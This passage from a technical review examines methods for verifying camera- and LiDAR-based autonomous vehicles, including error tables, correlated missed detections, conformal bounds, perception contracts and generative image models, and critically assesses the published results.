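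Two later papers extend the approach. *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees* (2025) applies it to causal analysis. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (Chi, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) checks several requirements at once. For each requirement, it fits a polynomial to the model checker's results and uses it to mark the parameter values that may violate the requirement. It then calculates how many random tests are needed to find the violations, given that one test can expose several violations. The fit needs more samples when there are more parameters. With a quadratic polynomial, 99% confidence and a 5% chance of a large error, it needs about 460 samples for two parameters and 2,900 for ten. At these sample sizes the certified fit tended to overfit, so Chi and colleagues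 used an uncertified one in their experiments and checked it with independent samples.

All of these guarantees apply only to new environments drawn from the same distribution as the sampled ones. In their experiments, Chi and colleagues use a uniform distribution, which they describe as a testing assumption and not a measurement. For a camera, each sample would be a day or an airport, so 10,000 images from one afternoon would count as one environment.

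### Composing simulations instead of tables

Watson and colleagues' summaries require a finite model. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea of reusable segments to a simulator. Statistical model checking estimates the probability of meeting a requirement from the share of simulated runs that meet it. Normally every new route needs new simulations, but Pomalapally and colleagues simulate each type of road segment once and combine the results for any route made of those segments.

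Two pieces of information must pass from one segment to the next. The first is how close the car has come to meeting or violating the requirement. For example, if the requirement forbids more than one near-stop, a small automaton records whether the car has already had one, and the method tracks the probability of each automaton state.

The second is the physical state of the car. Cars may enter an intersection faster after a straight road than they did in the separate intersection simulations. The method corrects for this by importance sampling, which weights each intersection run by the density of its starting state among cars leaving the straight road, divided by the density of that state in the separate simulations. It estimates both densities by smoothing the observed states.

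Pomalapally and colleagues assume that the two sets of states overlap. The correction needs this overlap because no weight can make up for a situation that never occurred in the intersection runs. The car's controller must also depend only on the current state. The smoothing is correct in the limit of unlimited data. For ordinary simulation with independent runs, a standard inequality gives the number of runs needed for a chosen accuracy, but the combined estimate has no such guarantee.

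Pomalapally and colleagues tested a neural driving policy in the MetaDrive simulator on seven routes and four requirements, and compared the combined estimates with direct simulation of each route. The combined estimates used 1,000 runs per segment type, and direct simulation used 1,000 runs per route. The average difference across the 28 combinations of route and requirement was 0.039. The largest was 0.116, for a requirement about sustained steering on a route with segments in random order, which they attribute to poor overlap.

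Some of the errors were systematic. For the two safety requirements on the five routes with a fixed order, the combined estimate was higher than the direct one in nine of ten cases, which makes the car look safer than it is. On one route, it gave a 0.616 probability of avoiding a second near-stop, compared with 0.538 in direct simulation.

With 15 minutes of simulation for each of the four segment types, the combined estimates differed from their 1,000-run values by 0.029 on average. The direct estimates, with 15 minutes for each route, differed from theirs by 0.039. These differences do not include the bias just described, because each method is compared with its own 1,000-run values. When the four segment types shared 15 minutes, the combined method's average difference rose to 0.038, about the same as for direct simulation. The combined method still saved time because the same 15 minutes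 of segment runs served all seven routes, while direct simulation needed 15 minutes for each.

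## Dependent frames and new environments

Using a separate table for each operating condition still relies on two assumptions. In the model that Watson and colleagues use, the sensor draws a new reading at every step from a distribution that depends only on the current state and the condition. Given the state and condition, an error in one frame does not change the probability of an error in the next. The model also assumes, like the TaxiNet study by Păsăreanu and colleagues, that the images encountered in operation come from the same distribution as the test data.

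### Why a missed object tends to stay missed

A car moving at 20 m/s with a camera that takes 20 images a second travels one metre between images. Suppose the network misses a dark car half hidden behind a van 40 metres ahead. The next image shows the same car and van at 39 metres. The network usually gives similar outputs for similar images, so it will probably miss the dark car again. The model's state includes the distance but not the dark car's colour or the van, so the model draws the next error as if these had changed.

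Trackers, which link detections from frame to frame, have the same problem. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) notes that the standard tracking model treats detections as independent across time steps, although detections at nearby times are highly correlated.

Many dangerous events consist of consecutive errors. In the scenario that Salvi and colleagues analysed, the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. The table below shows how much the probability of 14 consecutive misses depends on how long runs of misses last. In every row, the detector misses the car in 5% of frames, and the probability that a run of misses ends stays constant from frame to frame.

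| Average length of a miss | 14 misses in a row from a given frame | At least one miss in 14 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 frames (independent) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.51 |
| 2 frames | 0.000006 | 0.33 |
| 5 frames | 0.0027 | 0.17 |
| 20 frames | 0.026 | 0.08 |

All four detectors would have the same confusion matrix, because it counts single images.

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, show how small the computed probabilities can get. If a detector is 99% accurate, a crash requires 20 consecutive misses, and the misses are independent, the crash probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. For a simulated car that brakes behind another, they estimated a crash probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ by multiplying the miss probabilities of the individual frames. Those probabilities depend on the other vehicle's type, position and occlusion, which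 covers some causes of persistent misses, but Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that weather, time of day and reflections probably matter too. If any of these makes misses persist, the true probability could be many orders of magnitude higher.

Confidence intervals do not account for this error or for differences between pooled conditions. The detector whose misses last five frames on average has an 80% chance of missing again after a miss, but a confidence interval around its overall miss rate of 5% might extend only to 6%.

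The control loop makes the problem worse because perception errors often bring the vehicle into dangerous states. The three-state vehicle used earlier starts at the centre of its lane and reaches the edge only after an error. Its error rate of 0.2 at the edge comes from images of the edge in general. If the rate is 0.6 on images that follow an error, the probability of leaving the road within three moves is 0.114 instead of 0.038. Images collected by parking a vehicle at the edge would not show this higher error rate.

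### How long real misses last

In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) compared detectors with human annotations in two public driving data sets and found some very long misses. In one recording, BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras and a laser scanner, failed to match a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. In another, it missed the vehicle directly ahead for 38 frames at two frames per second, or about 19 seconds. Recordings in that data set last 20 seconds, so the miss may have lasted longer.

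BEVFusion missed about 40% of the cars in that data set. If misses were independent at that rate, the probability of 38 in a row would be about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶. The miss rate for this vehicle could have been higher because of its position or occlusion, but it would have to be 83% for such a run to have even a one in 1,000 chance.

Kaul and colleagues chose these two cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common long misses are. The matching rule also counts an object as missed if the detector places it more than 2 metres from its true position, and a planner might cope with an error of that size.

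*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) provides indirect evidence from a whole test set. Its monitor reads the internal activations of CenterPoint, a laser-scanner detector, and is trained to predict whether the detector misses any road user in a corridor ahead of the car. CenterPoint missed at least one in 15.25% of the test frames. The monitor's score is the probability that it ranks a random frame with a miss above a random frame without one, so guessing would score 0.5. With four frames of input, the monitor scored 0.692 for the current frame, 0.697 for half a second ahead and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds ahead.

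Misses that occurred at random would be impossible to forecast. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that persistent errors may contribute to the result. But crowded scenes also persist, and a model that includes crowding in its state would account for their contribution. A verifier would need the probability of a miss given a miss in the previous frame and the same state, which neither study reports.

The controller affects how long a miss must last to be dangerous. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports on attacks that made the vehicle ahead vanish from perception. On highways, gaps longer than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the reappearing vehicle as a new one and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. Because attacks caused these gaps, the study does not measure how often gaps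 this long occur naturally.

### Adding memory to the table

The simplest remedy is to let the probability of each output depend on the previous output as well as the state. Engineers estimate these probabilities by counting pairs of successive frames. The PRISM model of the three-state vehicle would not need a new variable, because it already stores the last estimate until the next one replaces it.

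Modeling the dependence between frames requires more data. The TaxiNet heading table would grow from 9 entries to 27, and a joint table of position and heading from 225 to 3,375. The images must come from continuous recordings, and the rows for frames that follow an error would have the least data. In 1,000 frames with a 5% miss rate, only about 50 frames follow a miss. If misses last five frames on average, those 50 frames come from about ten separate runs of misses.

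A model that uses only the last output also assumes that a miss is equally likely to end at every frame, however long it has lasted. This assumption is wrong if the detector misses most cars only briefly but hardly ever detects a few of them. A hidden error mode, such as "normal" or "blind", can represent this difference. The model then has a separate table for each mode and a small probability of switching between them. The mode works like the changing operating conditions in the previous section, except that it is unlabelled, so engineers have to infer it from the sequence of outputs. They can check whether they need it by comparing how often a miss continues after one frame with how often it continues after ten.

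Simulation researchers have used such memory for some years in perception error models, which take the true positions of surrounding objects and return what a flawed perception system would report. In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) connected one of these models to Apollo, an open-source driving system. A two-state Markov chain (detected or missed) determined whether Apollo received data about the vehicle ahead. They separately varied the overall share of detections and the average time in each state, which ranged up to 10 seconds.

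Apollo had to follow a vehicle to a red light. More frequent detection reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of gaps in detection mattered much more, and with short enough gaps Apollo could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

In other situations, frequent short errors can be more dangerous. In a second experiment, Apollo detected a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame but sometimes treated the pedestrian as a new object. As the probability of this error approached 0.5, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. Memory in the perception model can therefore raise or lower the computed risk, depending on how the controller uses past frames.

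The parameters in the 2020 study were invented. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, estimated them by running Apollo's perception software on nuScenes recordings. They divided the surroundings into zones 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide, with four levels of occlusion, and counted how often objects in each zone went from detected to missed and back. Because many zones had little data, they smoothed the estimates across neighbouring zones. Each resulting matrix could be used directly in a model checker's input. However, the annotations come only twice a second, so the matrices describe half-second steps and omit any gap in detection that begins and ends between two annotations.

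Designers have also started to use such models to build controllers. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models missed detections with a continuous-time Markov chain and uses that model to design a cruise controller. The method requires the switching rates to be known in advance, but the paper notes that they may vary with weather, traffic and light.

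### Testing a model in a new environment

The second assumption fails when a vehicle moves from the original environment, *E*, to a new one, *E*′, where none of the data was collected. Peper and colleagues' method measures how well an existing model fits *E*′.

1. Build an interval MDP from data collected in *E*, and compute a lower bound on the probability that the system meets its requirement. They write this bound as 1 − β.
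2. Record runs in *E*′, with the true and estimated state at each step.
3. For each state, combine the counts from *E*′ with the uniform Dirichlet prior described earlier. The result describes which rows of probabilities are plausible in the new environment.
4. Draw many rows from this distribution. The share that falls within the intervals from *E* is the validation confidence for that state.
5. Combine the values for all states into one figure, 1 − γ.

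The result is a nested guarantee: with probability 1 − γ, the system in *E*′ meets its requirement with probability at least 1 − β. The inner probability is about runs, while the outer one is about the engineer's uncertainty over the new environment. If 1 − γ is 0.9 and 1 − β is 0.69, the engineer can be 90% sure that at least 69% of runs in *E*′ will succeed. In the remaining 10% of cases there is no guarantee. (The printed theorem takes the outer probability over possible data sets from *E*′, but its proof supports only a probability given the one data set collected, and that probability depends on the prior.)

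The guarantee for *E*′ treats the intervals as a fixed specification that the new environment either meets or does not, so they need not be correct for *E*. The earlier objection to how Peper and colleagues divide the permitted error therefore affects only the width of the intervals here. Wider intervals are easier for a new environment to meet, but they allow worse cases, which lowers the safety that the checker can guarantee.

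The confidence also depends heavily on the amount of new data. Suppose a detector made 100 errors on 1,000 images of one state in *E*, so the 95% interval for its error rate is 0.082 to 0.120. A hand calculation gives the following validation confidences.

| Images from *E*′ | Errors | Validation confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 11 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | Above 0.99 |

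In the last three rows, the observed error rate is 11%, well inside the interval. Low confidence can therefore mean either that the environment has changed or that there are too few images to tell whether it has.

An improvement in perception also lowers the confidence. If the error rate in *E*′ were 2%, enough images would bring the confidence close to zero, although the system would probably be safer there. The guarantee holds if the error rates fall within the intervals, but a system can also be safe when they don't.

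### The waypoint experiment

Peper and colleagues first tested the method on the simulated agent that steers to a waypoint using noisy estimates. They recorded 1,000 runs in each of 14 environments. Four were the same as the original, and the agent succeeded in every run in them. In the other ten, they added a constant bias of 2.45 to 3.00 units to the estimates, and the success rate fell from 0.505 at the smallest bias to 0.025 at the largest. The validation confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 in the unchanged environments and 0.000 in all ten biased ones.

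The separation is perfect, but the test was easy. The agent succeeds if it gets within 2 units of the waypoint, so even the smallest bias tested sends it towards a point outside the target. The average error over a few dozen estimates would have revealed a shift that large. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller biases because they could not say conclusively whether those environments lay inside or outside the model. They counted an environment as outside only if the confidence interval for its success rate lay entirely below the model's guaranteed range, which began at 0.58. The results therefore do not show how the method responds to a moderate shift, such as one that lowers the success rate from 100% to 90%. Such a shift is also more likely to go unnoticed in operation.

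Some of the published settings are inconsistent. The paper gives the noise variance as 0.5 throughout for the training data, but as 0.5 to 4.0 for validation in what it calls the same environment. In a separate test of bin sizes, the validation confidence for bins 0.5 units wide was 0.406, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 for the same size in the main results. The same test gave 0.464 for bins 1.0 unit wide, 0.450 at 0.8 and 0.314 at 0.75, so confidence did not fall steadily as the bins became finer, contrary to the paper's claim. The bin-size test is a poor basis for choosing a bin width, given these results and the conflicting safety figures noted earlier.

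### From single states to the whole system

The figures of 0.65 to 0.78 are medians over states. A median of 0.78 means that half of the states have a confidence of at least 0.78, but nearly all the others could have a confidence of zero, including those next to a barricade. Peper and colleagues chose the median because some bins contain very few observations. As the table above shows, a bin with two images can have a confidence of 0.09 even if nothing has changed, and the minimum over all states would then be at most 0.09.

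They describe the minimum as conservative, but it is still too high for the nested guarantee, which needs every row to lie within its intervals at once. Each state has a separate Dirichlet distribution, so the probability of this is the product of all the states' confidences. The median confidence is 0.78, so at least half of the states have a confidence of 0.78 or less. If the runs visited 100 bins, the product would be at most 0.78⁵⁰, or about 4 in a million. For the product to reach 95% over all 576 bins, the average confidence per bin would need to be about 99.99%.

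The published medians are therefore useful as scores for detecting a change of environment, but they are not probabilities that the safety bound holds. Peper and colleagues prove their theorem for what they call their most conservative method, and the median does not meet the theorem's conditions. They suggest concentrating validation on the states that most affect the verification result, which would reduce the number of rows that need high confidence.

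An engineer with enough labelled data from *E*′ to reach such confidences could also build a new interval MDP from that data. Building and checking the waypoint model together took under three minutes, so computing time is no obstacle. Validating the old model makes more sense if a regulator has already approved it, or if engineers want an early warning before they have enough data for a new table.

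The method also keeps the assumption that frames are independent. Its formal model redraws the surroundings from *E* at every step, and validation compares only how often each estimate occurs in each state. If errors affected the same share of frames in *E*′ as in *E* but lasted ten times as long, *E*′ could still pass. Validation also counts every frame of a run as a separate observation, which overstates the evidence if the frames are correlated.

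### The mountain car and the limits of scale

The second case study is the mountain car, with noise added to the network's input images. A learned controller sets the direction of the push, and the car has to reach position 0.45 on the right-hand hill within 200 steps.

The paper gives a guaranteed success probability of 0.9991 for two starting states. In one, the car is at position 0.2 with a velocity of 0.07 per step, its top speed. In the other, it is at position 0.3 with a velocity of 0.06. Both states are on the final climb. Under the benchmark's standard equations of motion, a car in either state reaches the goal within four steps even if the controller pushes it backwards the whole way. These guarantees therefore provide no evidence about whether the network is good enough. The difficult part of the task is building up speed in the valley, and the paper states no guarantee for a start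 there.

Peper and colleagues validated this model with 50 further runs at the original noise level. They also show example images with up to five times as much noise, for which the error in the estimated position rises from 0.25 to 0.58, but they report no validation at these higher noise levels. The study shows that the method can process the outputs of a real vision network, but they did not test whether it can detect a change in the images.

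They call scalability the most obvious limitation. The mountain car model has about 23,000 transitions and took five minutes to build, even though its state has only two variables. With nonlinear motion, coarse bins make the model too conservative and fine bins make it too large. In both case studies, about four-fifths of the transitions the model allowed never occurred in real runs.

They also say that checking each state separately uses data inefficiently. The two-variable model needed about 100,000 images, and two more variables with 30 bins each would raise that to 90 million. They propose varying the bin sizes, and using Gaussian processes to let neighbouring states share data.

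## Error bounds, perception contracts and image generators as alternatives

A probability table needs labelled images for every discrete state, and it usually treats the network's errors as independent from one step to the next. Engineers can avoid one or both problems by instead bounding the size of the perception error, working out how much error the controller tolerates, or training a second network to generate the camera's images.

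### Bounding the error with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a set of measured errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose engineers record 99 runs of a vehicle and note the largest error in its position estimate during each run. The largest error in a new run is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so with probability 90% it is no greater than the 90th smallest of the 99 recorded errors. With *N* runs and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error. The method assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old and new runs is equally likely, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution.

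Reachability analysis then computes every state the vehicle could reach if the error took any value within the bound at each step. Suppose a vehicle corrects half of its estimated distance from the lane centre at every step, and the error is at most 0.4 m. Starting from the centre, it can be up to 0.2 m away after one step, 0.3 m after two and 0.35 m after three, but never more than 0.4 m. If the lane edge is 0.5 m from the centre, the vehicle stays in its lane in every run where the bound holds. If the bound holds throughout at least 95% of runs, the vehicle leaves the lane in at most 5% of them.

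Each measurement is the largest error in a whole run, so it doesn't matter if errors persist from frame to frame. This is an advantage over a table that treats frames as independent.

### Separate bounds for regions of the state space

If the network performs badly in only a few places, a single error bound is looser than necessary everywhere else. Engineers could instead calibrate a bound for each time step, but they would have to divide the permitted failure probability among the steps. For 90 steps and 95% overall confidence, the failure probability allowed at each step is 1/1,800, and a finite bound then requires at least 1,799 calibration runs.

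In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) divide the allowed failure probability among regions of the state space. For each region, they take the largest error there in each run and calibrate a bound on those errors. If the regions' failure probabilities add up to 5%, the union bound guarantees that all the bounds hold throughout a run with probability at least 95%. With seven regions, equal shares and 1,500 runs through a region, that region's bound is the tenth largest of the 1,500 errors taken from those runs.

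A genetic algorithm chooses where to cut the state space. It starts with 1,000 random sets of cuts, keeps the better half, and recombines and alters these sets over 100 generations. A set scores well if it gives narrow bounds, especially in regions the system visits often and early in a run, because early uncertainty grows during reachability analysis. The algorithm can also divide the permitted failure probability unevenly among regions. It uses 500 runs kept out of the final calibration, so the search cannot fit the cuts to the data used to calibrate the bounds.

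The first case study is the mountain car with blurred camera images. The table compares the results for equal shares at 95% confidence with the narrowest result from an earlier method that optimises how the bound varies over time.

| Bounds | Total width of reachable sets | Widest single step | Verification time | Test runs within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions | 9.845 | 0.456 | 116 hours | 95.1% |
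| Four regions | 5.266 | 0.168 | 107 hours | 95.4% |
| Seven regions | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256 hours | 95.2% |
| Time-based | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48 hours | 94.2% |

With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21% smaller than with the time-based method, but verification took five times as long. Unequal shares changed the total width by less than 4%.

The second case study is a model race car that senses a corridor with a laser scanner. Geng and colleagues' best reachable set here was 0.5% smaller (2.456 m² against 2.469 m²), although they describe their sets as significantly smaller in both studies. The verified distance from the wall improved slightly more, from 20 cm to 21 cm. The controller always steers fully left or fully right, so the analysis keeps splitting into branches. Merging similar branches until at most 25 remained reduced the analysis time from 212 hours to 49, but also reduced the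 verified distance to 9 cm.

The network's training images did not contain the blur, and the paper presents the experiment as a test under distribution shift. But the calibration runs contained the same blur as the test runs, so the experiment does not show that the bounds would still hold if conditions changed after calibration. Changing the controller would also require new calibration runs, because the vehicle would visit different states.

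### Coverage in a single operating condition

A 90% bound holds for 90% of runs drawn from the same mix of conditions as the calibration runs, a property called marginal coverage. Pooled calibration data do not provide conditional coverage, in which the bound holds for 90% of runs in each condition.

Suppose 500 runs take place by day and 500 by night, and the error exceeds the bound in 5 of the day runs and 95 of the night runs. Coverage is 90% overall, but 99% by day and 81% by night. A vehicle that operates only at night would exceed the bound almost twice as often as the engineers expect. If only a tenth of the runs took place at night, the bound could fail in every night run and still have 90% coverage overall. More calibration runs would not help, for the same reason they do not help a pooled table.

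Dividing the state space into regions does not solve this problem, because lighting is not part of the state. Engineers can instead calibrate a bound for each condition separately and use the widest one, which holds in each of those conditions with the chosen probability. This requires at least 19 runs per condition for a 95% bound and 999 for a 99.9% bound. As with separate tables, the bound does not cover conditions that nobody has listed.

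### Deriving the accuracy the controller needs

A perception contract is a set of acceptable state estimates for each true state. Engineers derive it from the controller and the safety requirement, then test whether the network's estimates fall within it.

For example, the vehicle that corrects half of its estimated distance from the lane centre has to stay within 0.5 m of the centre. When it is at the centre, the estimate can be wrong by up to 1 m in either direction. When it is at the right edge, any estimate between "at the centre" and "2 m to the right" keeps it in the lane, so it can tolerate an error of 1.5 m to the right but only 0.5 m to the left.

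In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) automated this for a simulated electric car that follows its lane using LaneNet, a lane-detection network. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into cells. In each cell, they fitted a linear formula for the network's typical estimate and computed the largest circle around that estimate that contained no unsafe estimates. They then checked the controller's code with these circles in place of the network. Finally, they ran the network on at least 300 images per cell and measured how many of its estimates fell inside the circle.

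With the finest grid, the share exceeded 90% in several cells but was close to zero near the lane centre, where the car is safest. It was low there because the requirement did not allow the car's tracking error to grow at any step, and a perfectly centred car can only achieve that with a perfect estimate. When Hsieh and colleagues instead required the tracking error to stay below a fixed limit, the drop at the centre disappeared. A low share can therefore result from either a strict requirement or a poor network.

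They warn against reading the share as the probability that the system is safe. The share comes from images spread uniformly over simulated states and surroundings, and the car will encounter a different mix. It also describes single frames rather than whole runs. If 99.9% of estimates meet the contract and violations are independent, about 10% of 100-frame runs still contain a violation. The proof does not cover those runs, although many would end safely.

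Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, replaced the circles with logical formulas. A learning algorithm proposes a formula that includes all the estimates observed so far, and a verifier either proves it safe or returns a counterexample. They acknowledge that engineers can test whether the network meets the contract but can't prove it. They also note that checking a vehicle's estimates against the contract reveals more than checking whether it crashed, because an estimate that did no harm at low speed on a dry road still violates the contract if it would be dangerous at high speed on a wet one.

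*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) extended contracts to flight systems with 6 and 12 state variables and identified conditions, such as a low sun, that could make a landing unsafe. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used a more general type of contract to find the range of lighting and other conditions in which a vision-based system remains stable.

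### Correcting the estimate while driving

A vehicle's true state is unknown on the road, so a contract that takes that state as input cannot be used there. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) instead maps each estimate to the error it might contain. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use the same idea to correct a cruise controller. Given an estimate, their method produces a set of states the vehicle might be in, and the controller chooses its action for the riskiest of them.

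They tested it in the CARLA simulator on 54 scenarios, made up of three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With YOLOv8n and LaneNet, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe (73%), and the corrected runs took on average 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception. (The detector dates from 2023 and an earlier draft of the paper exists, so the experiments are probably older than the 2026 date suggests.)

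In all 12 remaining scenarios, the true state was outside the set at some point. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, whereas the safety theorem requires 100%. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one controller, while another controller had none.

Miao and colleagues fit the set to about 5,000 data points with a neural network instead of deriving it from the controller's needs. In this respect, the method resembles an error bound without the conformal guarantee. The theorem also assumes that any action safe in the riskiest state is safe in the others. This assumption fails if the car might be near either edge of the lane, because steering away from one edge moves it towards the other.

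### Generating the camera's images

An image generator is a network that produces the image a camera would take in a given state. Connecting it to the perception network and controller gives a single function from states to actions. Verification software can analyse this function for a range of states at once, which it cannot do with a real camera.

Early versions used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which vary their images by feeding random numbers, called latents, into the generator. These latents have no physical meaning, so an engineer cannot tell which weather a proof over a range of latents covers. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the latents and trained the generator so that the controller responds to generated images as it does to real ones. On four simulated tasks, the computed bounds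 on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. But because this generator produces only one image per state, the analysis leaves out changes in light and weather.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) restores the variation with latent variables that represent physical quantities. Its main example is a simulated car that must stop before an obstacle. The colour version has one latent variable, the height of the sun, and was trained on 32 by 32 pixel images from CARLA. The verifier allows the sun to be anywhere from the horizon to directly overhead, and to move at every step, twenty times a second. Real sunlight varies less than this, so the result is conservative.

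They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to prove for each cell that the car always stops in time. For comparison, Cai and colleagues had analysed a greyscale GAN in 2025.

| Generator | Verification by | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
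| Colour model with sun height | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the unsafe cells have little to do with perception. According to the published equations, the car could not stop in time from about 32% of the starting conditions even if it braked fully from the first step.

All but three of the undecided colour cells had not yet been analysed, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing them would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours. They also had to replace the benchmark's perception network with a simpler one. In a 10-GPU-hour test, they verified 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with a full-size network of the original type, although the full-size network's distance errors were less than half as large.

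### Whether the generated images are faithful

Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that nothing formally guarantees that a generated image matches what the camera would see. They measured fidelity by comparing generated images with simulated frames that were not used to train the generator. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, their colour model scored 0.823 and the earlier colour GAN 0.489. Part of this gap may come from the data, because their model was trained on the same collection of drives that supplied the test frames, while the GAN's training data are unpublished. The most complete proof, in which they decided every cell, is for the greyscale GAN, one of the least faithful generators, with a score of only 0.449.

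Pixel similarity is also an indirect measure, because a generator can reproduce the road and sky almost perfectly but omit the small reflection that makes the network miss an obstacle. For safety, the generated and real images need to lead to the same action, and Geng, Li and colleagues train for this. Their proofs still hold only for the system with the generated images, and the researchers leave a statistical bound on the remaining difference to future work. Conformal prediction could supply this bound if engineers recorded the largest difference in action during each of many real runs. The resulting guarantee would be probabilistic, with the same dependence on the mix of conditions.

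Some generators are built from geometry instead of trained. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, calculate how a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign or runway marking, appears from any camera position. They can then certify a limit on the error in the estimated position, provided the real black-and-white image differs from the calculated one by no more than a set amount of pixel noise. Testing is again needed to determine whether images taken in rain meet this condition. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) builds whole scenes from such transformed objects and bounds the reachable states, so far for simple simulated control tasks.

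### Comparing the methods

| | Probability table | Error bound | Perception contract | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Labelled images of every state | Complete labelled runs with the final controller | Labelled images to fit and test each cell | Labelled images to train and test the generator |
| Result | Failure probability | Upper limit on the failure probability, if the reachable states are safe | Proof that holds while estimates meet the contract, plus the share that do | Proof for every image the generator can produce |
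| Rare errors | Count in proportion to their frequency, if the data contain them | Ignored below the permitted failure probability, otherwise possible at every step | Outside the proof if they break the contract | Covered only if the generator can produce the images that cause them |
| Main limit on scale | Number of states and estimates | Reachability analysis | Number of cells | Size of the images and networks |

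TaxiNet shows why it helps to record how often errors occur, as a table does. The network assigns the wrong heading bin to about 9% of bright images, so if errors are independent, about 97% of 40-step runs contain at least one such error. A 95% error bound in the binned model would have to allow for a wrong heading, and a worst-case analysis would assume that error at every step. Two wrong turns in the same direction take the aircraft past its heading limit, so the error bound could not be used to prove the aircraft safe in bright light or in the dark. With a separate table for each lighting condition, as shown earlier, the failure probability is below 1% in bright light but at least 50% in the dark.

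A contract for TaxiNet would allow every estimate that keeps the aircraft within the 15 safe states. In the 2023 tables, 91% of estimates satisfy this contract when the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing right. The other 9% violate it, so the proof fails. A model checker that uses the tables accounts for both the 9% and how often the aircraft gets into that position.

The table can also reach small failure probabilities with much less data, provided that its independence assumption is correct. If a failure requires two errors that each occur on 1% of images, the table gives a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a few thousand images are enough to estimate the two rates. A conformal bound at the same level requires at least 9,999 complete runs, or 69,999 if the allowed failure probability is split equally among seven regions. With the minimum number of runs, the bound is as wide as the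 largest error in the data. However, it remains valid even if the two errors always occur together. The true failure probability is then 1%, a hundred times the table's estimate.
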